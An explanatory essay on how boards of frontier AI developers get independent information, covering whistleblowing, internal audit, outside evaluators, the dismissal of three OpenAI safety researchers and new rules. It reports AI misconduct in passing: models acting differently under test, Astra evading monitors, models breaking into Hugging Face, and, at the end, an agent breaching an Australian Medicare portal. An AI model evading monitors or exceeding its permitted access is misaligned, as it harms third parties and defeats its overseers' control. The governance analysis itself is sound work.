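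Term limits address the loyalty that builds up over years of working together. They matter less at young companies, and very short terms can make the problem worse. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so each trustee soon needs the others' votes again. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve a single eight-year term and cannot be reappointed, so they don't have to please anyone to keep their seats.

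### Getting a concern past management

A warning about an AI model normally goes from an engineer to a manager, then a senior executive, then the chief executive before it reaches the board. Any of them can stop it or make it sound less serious, often in good faith.

Private sessions are the simplest way for a board to bypass managers. Under the IIA's model, the head of internal audit can meet the board without managers present, and must report any interference with the auditors' independence. A board can meet its head of safety in the same way. These meetings should be scheduled every quarter so that an executive doesn't have to request one and thereby reveal that something is wrong.

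Staff who report problems also need protection. The IIA's draft statement included several safeguards for the independence of a company's assurance function, among them protection from retaliation. The Society for Corporate Governance asked the IIA to say that the function may be independent enough without all of them. That is reasonable for reporting lines, which a company can arrange in several ways, but it is harder to see what could replace protection from dismissal.

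Hotlines let junior staff reach the board. After the accounting fraud at Enron, the American energy company, Congress required the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' complaints about accounting. Anthropic has had to follow this rule since it went public, but the rule doesn't cover complaints about dangerous models.

California's SB 53 does something similar for catastrophic risks. Large AI developers must let employees who work on such risks report dangers anonymously, and must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. They must also share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule may be too slow. If an engineer reported a flaw a week before a launch, the directors might first read about it nearly three months after the launch.

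The companies have their own reporting channels. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report concerned that officer. The board option addresses an obvious conflict of interest, but the officer also approves releases with the chief executive and may not want to hear that a release was a mistake.

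Anonymity is hard to preserve in a small team. If four people have seen a test result, a report about it can only have come from one of them or from someone they told. Executives may also try to identify the person who made the report. In 2016 someone wrote anonymously to Barclays, the British bank, to complain about a senior recruit. Jes Staley, the chief executive, asked the bank's security staff to identify the writer. They failed, and British regulators later fined him £642,430. The board cut his bonus by £500,000 but let him keep his job, and that decision may have shaped how staff saw the board's priorities more than a written policy would.

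British banks must also appoint a non-executive director as "whistleblowers' champion", who is responsible for ensuring that the reporting system works and that the bank protects those who use it. An AI company could do the same at little cost. Staff would know which director to call, and that director would find it hard to deny responsibility if the system failed.

### Ethics boards as a contact point

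Employees might also take their concerns to an ethics board, a group that a company appoints to promote ethical behaviour. It is separate from the board of directors and usually only advises. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw and whose research lead threatens to fire them if they speak up. The ethics board could take the case to the directors' risk committee, which can make management act. It could also help the engineer find a lawyer.

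An ethics board that is independent of management should be easier to trust than the company's own departments. Because the board belongs to the company or has a contract with it, an engineer could also show it secret test results that would be dangerous in public. But employees have to know about its role and trust it, and at least one member needs experience with whistleblowing. Schuett and colleagues call the idea very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". Employees take a risk without any benefit if they confide in a board that can neither keep their reports confidential nor change a decision.

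Ethics boards at technology companies have a mixed record. Google closed an advisory council on AI in 2019, a week after announcing it, because of protests over some of its members. Nine of the eleven members of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions, but only about content on Meta's social networks.

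The members of Axon's ethics board who resigned attracted a lot of attention, but afterwards they could no longer see what the company was doing. An ethics board is therefore useful as an extra way to raise concerns with the directors, but it is a poor substitute for them. It may do harm if other teams assume that it has checked a risk and become less careful.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the end of September 2026. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published a letter a week later.

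OpenAI says the three safety researchers broke its rules on confidential information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a company statement that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI told Forlini that all three were involved in a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

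The researchers deny wrongdoing, and each describes a different problem:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing the rules for an investigation without precedent.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
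- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that people can still check what the systems are doing, for instance by reading their written reasoning. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

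In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking information to a news site whose article described a supposed new design that would make models harder to monitor. They argue that the article damaged their own work. They ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'.

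The two accounts are partly compatible. A company that holds dangerous information has good reason to enforce confidentiality, and staff can break a rule while trying to make AI safer. OpenAI may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing more secrets or harming the people involved. But if the rules were as unsettled as the researchers say, dismissal without a written reason was a harsh way to clarify them. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can only guess what is safe to say to METR.

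Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that the company had given him a warning for sharing a memo about weak security with board members. OpenAI said that he had leaked information and that it had not dismissed him for raising concerns with the board.

No public account shows whether directors approved the 2026 dismissals, heard about them in advance or reviewed the evidence afterwards. Korbak and colleagues write that Balesni did his work on monitoring "in coordination and discussion with board members" and top executives. They also mention a rumour that a "board-level memo" was shared, and say OpenAI never raised this allegation with them. They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies, but only after they had lost their jobs.

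OpenAI could give senior safety staff, and anyone who works with outside investigators, some of the protection that the IIA's model gives the head of internal audit. Management could still dismiss them for misconduct, but only after the committee had examined the evidence and heard the employee's side.

The committee could still do this for Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It could question them and the executives, read the investigators' findings and tell staff whether it agreed with the decision, without publishing any secrets. Christiano would first have to decide whether to take part, because METR grew out of an organisation he founded.

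## How the board gets information that management does not control

Directors need sources of information that reach them sooner than letters from dismissed staff do, and that don't require employees to risk their careers.

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when a principal delegates work to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) treats the board as the principal and the executives as its agents. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives have most of the facts, and they may tell directors only what they think directors want to hear. This gap in knowledge is called an information asymmetry.

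The gap is especially awkward because directors use a chief executive's report on a safeguard both to help decide whether a release is safe and to judge how well the chief executive is doing the job. An executive who reports a failure is therefore partly reporting on their own performance. Asking for longer reports does little to solve this, because executives choose what goes into them and a part-time director who receives 500 pages before a meeting will rely on the summary.

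### One test result on its way to the board

The hypothetical $2 billion company has built the stronger safeguard for its model, which finds weaknesses in computer networks. The board allows a general release only if the chance of the $50 billion accident is at most 0.1%, so the safeguard may let through no more than 0.5% of serious attempts to get past it. Testers on the research team succeed in nine of 600 attempts, or 1.5%. At that rate, the chance of the accident is 0.3% and the expected loss is $150 million, more than the $100 million the release would earn. Management may not approve such a release without the board.

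Information usually reaches the board through the research lead, the head of research and the chief executive. The research lead leaves out six of the nine successes because they all used the same trick, which the engineers have since blocked. That leaves three successes in 600, or exactly 0.5%. The head of research tells the chief executive that the safeguard met its target after some fixes. The chief executive concludes that the release is within the limit and goes ahead without a board vote.

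Nobody in this chain has lied, but nobody has retested the safeguard since the fix, and three successes in 600 attempts are weak evidence that it meets the target. If the true rate were 1%, testers would still see three or fewer successes about 15% of the time. The directors can't raise either point because they never see the figures.

Even executives who understand a warning may not pass it on to the board. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. An executive who has already decided that a concern shouldn't delay the work has little reason to report it.

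A chief risk officer can take the test result straight to the board's risk committee. But the risk staff first have to learn of it, and they may receive the same summary as the chief executive. Schuett, citing research on financial firms, warns that people in the second line may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The company can reduce this danger by letting risk staff open the raw test records, where they would find all nine successes.

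Even with full access, risk staff are never fully independent of management. They help to write the policies and choose the tests, so if they reported that the tests were poor, they would partly be criticising their own work. They also work daily with people who want to launch products, and may come to share their view of risk. Risk staff could refuse to help design a safeguard so that they could judge it impartially, but they would then be much less useful to the engineers.

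Risk officers usually depend on management for their jobs. Paul Moore, the head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, lost his job in 2004 after warning, by his account, that the bank was growing too fast for its controls. HBOS replied that KPMG, which was also the bank's auditor, had investigated his claims and found no merit in them. HBOS came close to collapse in 2008 and needed a government rescue. This suggests that Moore's warning deserved a better hearing, though it doesn't prove that his dismissal was improper.

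European banks now need the approval of the board's supervisory members to remove the head of risk management. An AI company could adopt the same rule. This would make it harder for management to dismiss the chief risk officer, but the officer would still be judging work that their own staff had helped produce.

Internal auditors have no part in the release and report to the board's audit committee. According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells directors how high the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them how far they can trust that report. In the invented case, the auditors might sample the test records, see that the research lead had dropped six successes, and find that the company has no rule about when testers may do this. This finding would improve every later test, but it could reach the directors months after the launch because auditors normally follow a plan instead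 of checking each result as it comes in.

An outside evaluator can attack the safeguard itself, and the research team cannot edit its count. But it sees only the version of the model that the company provides, for as long as the company allows. Schuett adds that outsiders may lack context, that companies may not want to show them unfinished research, and that an audit covers only one point in time. If the engineers retrain the model a week later, the evaluator's result may no longer apply. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight.

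If the head of research ordered the evaluator's report, it may also go to them first. It then has to pass through the same managers as the original test result.

### What a separate route is worth

If each of the three managers between the testers and the board passes on bad news 80% of the time, the board hears it 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If a separate route, such as internal audit, also brings the board bad news 70% of the time, both routes fail in 15% of cases (49% × 30%), so the board hears the news 85% of the time.

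This calculation assumes that a failure in one route does not make a failure in the other more likely. The table shows how much the result depends on that assumption.

| Arrangement | Chance that the board hears the bad news |
|---|---|
| Three managers who each pass it on 80% of the time | 51% |
| Three better managers who each pass it on 90% of the time | 73% |
| The 80% managers and a separate 70% route that fails independently | 85% |
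| The same two routes, both relying on the research lead's record | 76% |
| The same two routes, with the separate one delivering everything the managers deliver | 70% |

In the case with the shared record, neither route works if the research lead leaves out the problem, which happens 20% of the time. When the lead does record it, the two other managers pass it on 64% of the time, and the separate route has to work 87.5% of the time to keep its overall rate of 70%. Both routes fail in 4.5% of the cases where the problem is recorded, so the board hears about it in the other 95.5% of those cases, or about 76% of all cases. If the separate route delivers everything the managers would have delivered, the board hears about the problem in only 70% of all cases.

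The percentages are invented, but they show why a board should ask where each report gets its data. An auditor who works from the research lead's summary gives much less protection than one who works from the testers' logs.

Silence is also more reassuring when the board has an independent route than when all its news comes through the chief executive. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious problem in any quarter and no route ever raises a false alarm. If the board relies on the three managers and hears nothing, the chance of a problem falls only to 11%. If it also has the independent route and still hears nothing, the chance falls to about 3.5%.

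When information reaches the board by more routes, directors get more reports and may stop reading them carefully. Schuett mentions that boards can suffer "assurance fatigue" when several providers check a company without coordinating. He recommends that AI developers have their risk staff, auditors and outside evaluators use the same terms and thresholds, share information and combine their reports where appropriate.

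This saves directors time, but it can also make the routes less independent. If the auditors rely on the risk staff's checks and an executive edits the joint report, one mistake or omission can affect everything the board reads. A board can avoid most of this problem by approving a single plan for who checks what, while still receiving each provider's main findings in the provider's own words.

### The case for internal audit at AI developers

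In 2024 Schuett still found no public evidence that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or a board risk committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic lists its shares, does not require companies to have internal auditors, so going public does not by itself ensure that a developer has them.

His main argument is that nobody else in these companies has the job of finding out whether risk management works. The tests for dangerous capabilities are a good example, since they can mislead a board in several ways:

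- The company may never test for a capability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask industry bodies what other developers test for.
- A result from the laboratory may not hold in the real world. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, and so learn how much confidence a result deserves.
- The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it. Auditors could attend the discussions of the results and challenge convenient interpretations.
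- A model may behave differently when it detects a test. Auditors with enough technical skill could check whether it is capable of such deception and inclined to it.

The last danger was mostly hypothetical when Schuett wrote about it. OpenAI has since reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to. The model is now another possible source of misleading information, so executives may be as badly informed as the board.

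Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a company follows its own frontier safety framework. A framework may require a pause if the safeguards are inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Staff might complete every step on paper without seriously considering whether the safeguards are adequate. An auditor could interview them, read the drafts and watch the decision being made. An auditor who did this at the invented company would notice that "met its target after some fixes" meant that nobody had repeated the test.

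He also suggests that whistleblowers could take their concerns to internal audit, for much the same reasons that he and his co-authors gave for ethics boards.

The most practical objection is that internal auditors arrive too late. Schuett acknowledges this complaint from other industries but attributes it to how companies set up the function rather than to an inherent flaw. That is only partly convincing for AI, because an audit that takes three months could not have informed a decision made as quickly as the one to release Astra. Auditors can be more useful between releases, by checking the testing and reporting rules before anyone knows which result those rules will affect. If they start giving an opinion on every launch, they will come close to doing the second line's work, which they will later have to audit.

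Another objection is that executives can informally influence internal auditors, even those who formally report to the board. Some studies have found auditors siding with the managers they were supposed to check. Some companies also use internal audit to train future managers, so an auditor may be reviewing a future boss. Schuett accepts that independence takes constant effort and recommends complementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards. The board can help by setting the head auditor's pay and budget, and by asking at private meetings which records managers were slow to hand over.

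Many internal auditors would also struggle to judge an AI company's tests. The profession has traditionally focused on finance, and few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett proposes that developers hire both auditors and AI specialists and train each group in the other's field. Developers can also commission outside specialists for technical work, such as testing the company's security by trying to breach it. He also expects auditors to use AI tools, which have improved greatly since he wrote. But an auditor who uses the company's own model to check its tests has to trust the system being examined, so the audit and the tests might fail for the same reason.

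Established methods are also scarce. Schuett takes six conditions for a good audit from research on information technology, including a clear scope, enough time and support from senior management. Each is difficult for a frontier developer to meet. Methods quickly go out of date, commercial pressure shortens the time for audits, and executives who see no legal need for auditors may not support them.

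Schuett also considers the delay that auditors would cause. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors might have found flaws that delayed the release by weeks or months more. He replies that rushed releases are expensive too, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example gives his argument little support because an auditor of risk management might well have missed a wrong answer in a demonstration. The better reply is that a delay is worthwhile if the original tests were unreliable. In the invented case, repeating the 600 attempts would take far less effort than building the safeguard did.

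On the whole, the objections are good reasons to design the internal audit function carefully, but not to leave it out. Internal auditors are better suited to making the other reports to the board more reliable, and a board would be unwise to expect them to stop a dangerous release at the last minute. The research Schuett cites on their value comes from other industries.

### Who should hire the outside auditor

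Companies have already debated whether the auditors who check their accounts are independent of management. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen would have risked losing both fees by challenging Enron's executives.

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a listed company's audit committee, rather than its executives, directly responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor. Every member of the committee must be an independent director, and the auditor reports to the committee. The firm that audits a company may not also keep its books or carry out its internal audits. The partner in charge must hand over to another partner after five years, and the law bars executives from misleading or pressuring the auditors.

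An AI company's board could apply the same rules to safety. A committee of independent directors would choose the evaluator, agree on what it will examine, order management to provide access and receive the full report at the same time as the chief executive. Management would still have to check the report for dangerous details before it was shared more widely, but it could not narrow the questions or end the contract after unwelcome findings.

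The comparison with accounting has limits. Financial auditors compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting standards, and a public regulator inspects the auditors' work. AI evaluators have much less to rely on. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. METR has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Schuett notes that it regards itself as a research organisation, not an auditor.

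Directors also have to know enough to choose an evaluator and understand its findings. *Audit committees focusing on emerging risks like AI* (Cohn, 2026) describes a survey by the Center for Audit Quality, an accounting industry group, and the firm Deloitte, which found that audit committees were doing more to oversee AI but that their members' readiness was still developing. At an AI developer, a committee with technical members, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, seems better suited to this work than an ordinary audit committee.

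A more basic problem is that the committee hires the evaluator on behalf of the company. This protects the board from its executives, but it protects the public much less. In the invented case, directors who considered only shareholders would want the $100 million release to go ahead, so they would prefer an evaluator who found the safeguard adequate.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much it can matter how auditors are hired. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them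 a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. Testing a frontier model is also much harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, and only a few organisations can do it. Still, the experiment suggests that an evaluator whom the developer neither chooses nor pays would be more likely to report bad news. Governments could build such a system by collecting fees from developers and assigning qualified evaluators to them. Until they do, the board committee should appoint the evaluator so that executives don't choose who examines their work.

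### The European Union's Code of Practice

Schuett complained that the European Union's AI Act had no rules on internal audit, but thought a planned code of practice might include some. The Code, published in July 2025, divides responsibilities in a way that closely resembles the three lines model. Its drafters included Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who have both written papers with Schuett.

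By signing the Code, developers of the most capable general-purpose models commit to defining who oversees "systemic risks", who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. These risks include help with chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

The Code also describes an arrangement it presumes to be sufficient. A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the work. The executives in charge of research and products manage the risks from their own activities. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them. This executive cannot also run research or product development. Someone such as a head of internal audit gives assurance to the supervising body, with outside help where appropriate.

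The ban on combining the two executive jobs addresses the conflict of interest in the invented company, where the head of research both wanted the release and reported on its safety. But both executives may still report to the chief executive. The Code also lets companies adapt the responsibilities to their own structure and does not require every developer to have an internal audit department. A company could therefore sign the Code and still give its directors fairly weak assurance.

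Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### The White House accord

Meta did agree to a similar structure in the United States. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories for the companies were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants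 Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

The two-page accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
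3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement. It receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The board committee's right to hear from all these people is the most useful part of the accord for directors. In the invented company, the testers' team and the outside evaluator would both report to the committee, so the chief executive would no longer be its only source of information. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Zuckerberg put some emphasis on this point, describing "multiple layers" of auditing and oversight, and the companies agreed that their boards would independently review the auditors' reports.

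| Three lines model | EU Code of Practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Board | A board committee or another independent body oversees the work | An independent board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems |
| First line | Executives in charge of research and products manage the risks | Internal controls monitor models in training and deployment |
| Second line | An executive who does not run research or products supports and monitors the work | An internal team checks the controls |
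| Third line | Internal audit or an equivalent gives assurance to the supervising body | The same internal team, if it is independent of management |
| External assurance | Outsiders contribute where appropriate | An external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |

The accord's internal team could belong to either the second line or the third, depending on who can dismiss its head. If the chief executive can, it is a second-line team with access to the board. If only the board committee can, it is close to internal audit. A company that wants the weaker, second-line version can call its existing safety staff the internal team and change very little.

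The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the dates that the six companies agreed with the administration's AI task force. SpaceX now replaces xAI, which it owns, among the six. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

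The commitment about the board is weaker. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" its independent committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have had a month by then, and the standards may be only days old. The committee can confirm that the team and the auditor exist, but it will probably learn little about whether the controls work. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

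Nobody can enforce these promises. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows that governments might later make the measures law. Duball reports that Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said the only way to reduce harm to Americans is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but one that leaves other questions unanswered.

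The most specific criticism comes from Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, which sells technology audits and AI assurance. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the assessors' work.

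She acknowledges that her firm would probably gain if developers had to hire accredited assessors. The criticism is still sound, because Congress found similar rules necessary for financial auditors. She also concedes that assurance firms lack some of evaluators' technical knowledge, and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess a whole AI system.

Desai's list omits who appoints the auditor. The companies agreed to "hire an external auditor", which lets a chief executive choose one. Everyone who signed was an executive, although the fourth layer is a job for their boards. At Meta and SpaceX, the executive who signed controls most of the votes that elect the directors, including those who will sit on the independent committee.

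## Transparency towards people outside the company

A board committee can read every auditor's report and still tell the public nothing about what it learned or did. The people who would bear most of the losses from an AI accident then cannot know whether the directors are doing their job.

In the three lines model, transparency means that the board itself accounts to stakeholders for how it governs. Much of what AI companies publish is instead about their models or what management did. A system card, which a developer releases with a new model, describes how the model performed in tests, and a blog post about an accident is management's account of its own conduct. Either may be honest and detailed, but readers won't learn from it whether the directors saw the test results before the launch or asked anyone to repeat a test.

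An outsider who wants to judge a board needs to know:

- its remit, including which decisions it makes itself;
- its members' interests in the company and in other businesses;
- what managers and auditors told it, and when;
- what it decided;
- whether management then fixed the problems.

The invented company could look excellent on the first two items, because its board has set a clear risk limit and its directors might all be impartial experts. But the directors never saw that attackers had beaten the safeguard nine times in 600 attempts, and an outsider would discover this only from the third item.

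### What companies have to disclose

American securities law's disclosure rules for boards mostly cover what the board is responsible for and whether directors have conflicts of interest. Before its annual meeting, a listed company must describe the board's role in overseeing risk, name the directors it considers independent and disclose any dealings worth more than $120,000 with a director. Since 2023 it has also had to explain how the board oversees cybersecurity risks and how directors hear about them. A company can comply by writing that a committee receives quarterly briefings, without revealing what was in them.

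These rules now apply to Anthropic. Its prospectus explains in detail who elects the directors, but Stokel-Walker points out that it leaves unclear who has the final say on a dangerous release.

If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, a securities rule requires the company to disclose this within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. A director at Anthropic could therefore make a dispute about safety public, but would have to resign to do so.

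Delaware requires public benefit corporations, at least every two years, to give shareholders a statement of the goals the board has set for the public benefit and how well the company has met them. The company doesn't have to show the statement to anyone else unless its charter or bylaws require it.

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so most of the securities rules do not apply to it. Its directors' names are public, so *OpenAI Report Card* could establish that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The site concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Nobody outside OpenAI can count the warnings its directors have received. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit tax specialist, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies have to publish so little.

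OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general give public officials better information than the public gets. Californians, for example, only learn what safety committee members tell their attorney general if the attorney general publishes it or uses it in court.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a frontier safety framework that covers their internal governance, though it need not mention the board. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact passages to protect security or trade secrets if they explain why.

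The law also requires developers to report privately to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers normally send the office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under the state's public records law.

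The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

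New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators agreed to amend it to follow the California law closely, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Both laws have opponents in Washington. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order cannot repeal a state law, so developers have to comply unless Congress overrides the states or a judge blocks the laws.

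| What an outsider needs | Rules for listed companies | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | OpenAI's agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's remit | A general description of how it oversees risk | Internal governance, with no duty to mention the board | The safety committee's power to halt releases is public |
| Directors' interests | Independence, shareholdings and large dealings with the company | Nothing | A minimum number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board |
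| What managers told the board | How it hears about cybersecurity, but not what it hears | Nothing public | Committee members can tell officials in private |
| What the board decided | A few events, such as a change of chief executive | Nothing about the board | Officials get notice of some Foundation decisions |
| Whether management fixed the problem | Some details of major cyberattacks on the company | Officials hear of the most serious incidents | Officials can ask in private |

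None of these rules requires a company to publish what its directors heard about a particular model, how they voted on its release or whether a fix they ordered worked. When such facts become public, it is usually through other channels. The public learned from Zico Kolter's court testimony about the delays that OpenAI's safety committee had requested, and the committee has not published its own report on them. The letter from Korbak and colleagues about their dismissal is one of the few documents sent to the committee that outsiders can read.

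Employees take a legal risk if they disclose information to the press or a private safety organisation. After the dismissals, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or report internally, but not those who make these outside disclosures. He thinks the protection probably shouldn't extend to them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

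### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders of a listed company can ask for more information by putting a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. These proposals are usually advisory, so a board can disregard even one that wins a majority. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, won 37.5% of the vote at Apple for a report on the company's use of AI. A proposal at Microsoft for a report on the risks of how it obtains AI training data won about 36%. A proposal at Amazon for a board committee on AI won only about a tenth of the vote. Investors may find it easier to support a report than a change to the board, but neither the Apple nor the Microsoft report would have covered what directors knew about a dangerous model.

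Founder control makes shareholder vote results harder to interpret. At Meta, a proposal that Mark Zuckerberg opposes can get at most about 39% of the vote. If everyone voted and such a proposal got 20%, it would appear heavily defeated even though slightly more than half of the other shareholders' votes supported it. At Alphabet, where the founders hold just over half of the votes, the same result would mean that about 40% of the other shareholders' votes supported the proposal.

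Shareholders have also found it harder to get proposals onto the ballot. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that its staff would no longer rule on most companies' requests to exclude proposals for the season ending in September 2026. A company could exclude a proposal if it stated that it had a reasonable basis, and a shareholder who disagreed would have to sue. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, also lets listed companies limit proposals to shareholders with at least $1 million in shares or 3% of the votes.

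Some large investors and their advisers have policies on AI. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has argued since 2023 that boards should be accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, introduced a policy for 2025 meetings under which it may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders.

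The Glass Lewis policy has two weaknesses as a check on AI risk. It considers only harm to shareholders, so it leaves out the $48 billion that third parties would lose in the hypothetical case. Glass Lewis also has to know what directors did before it can blame them, and companies don't have to publish that.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while carrying out a task for the company's researchers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to reconstruct what happened next. The government tabled these records in parliament after a senator asked for them.

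Researchers had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, to look into medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

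OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face incident led them to review old tests and training runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. It used the agency's address for public reports of security flaws. Agency staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

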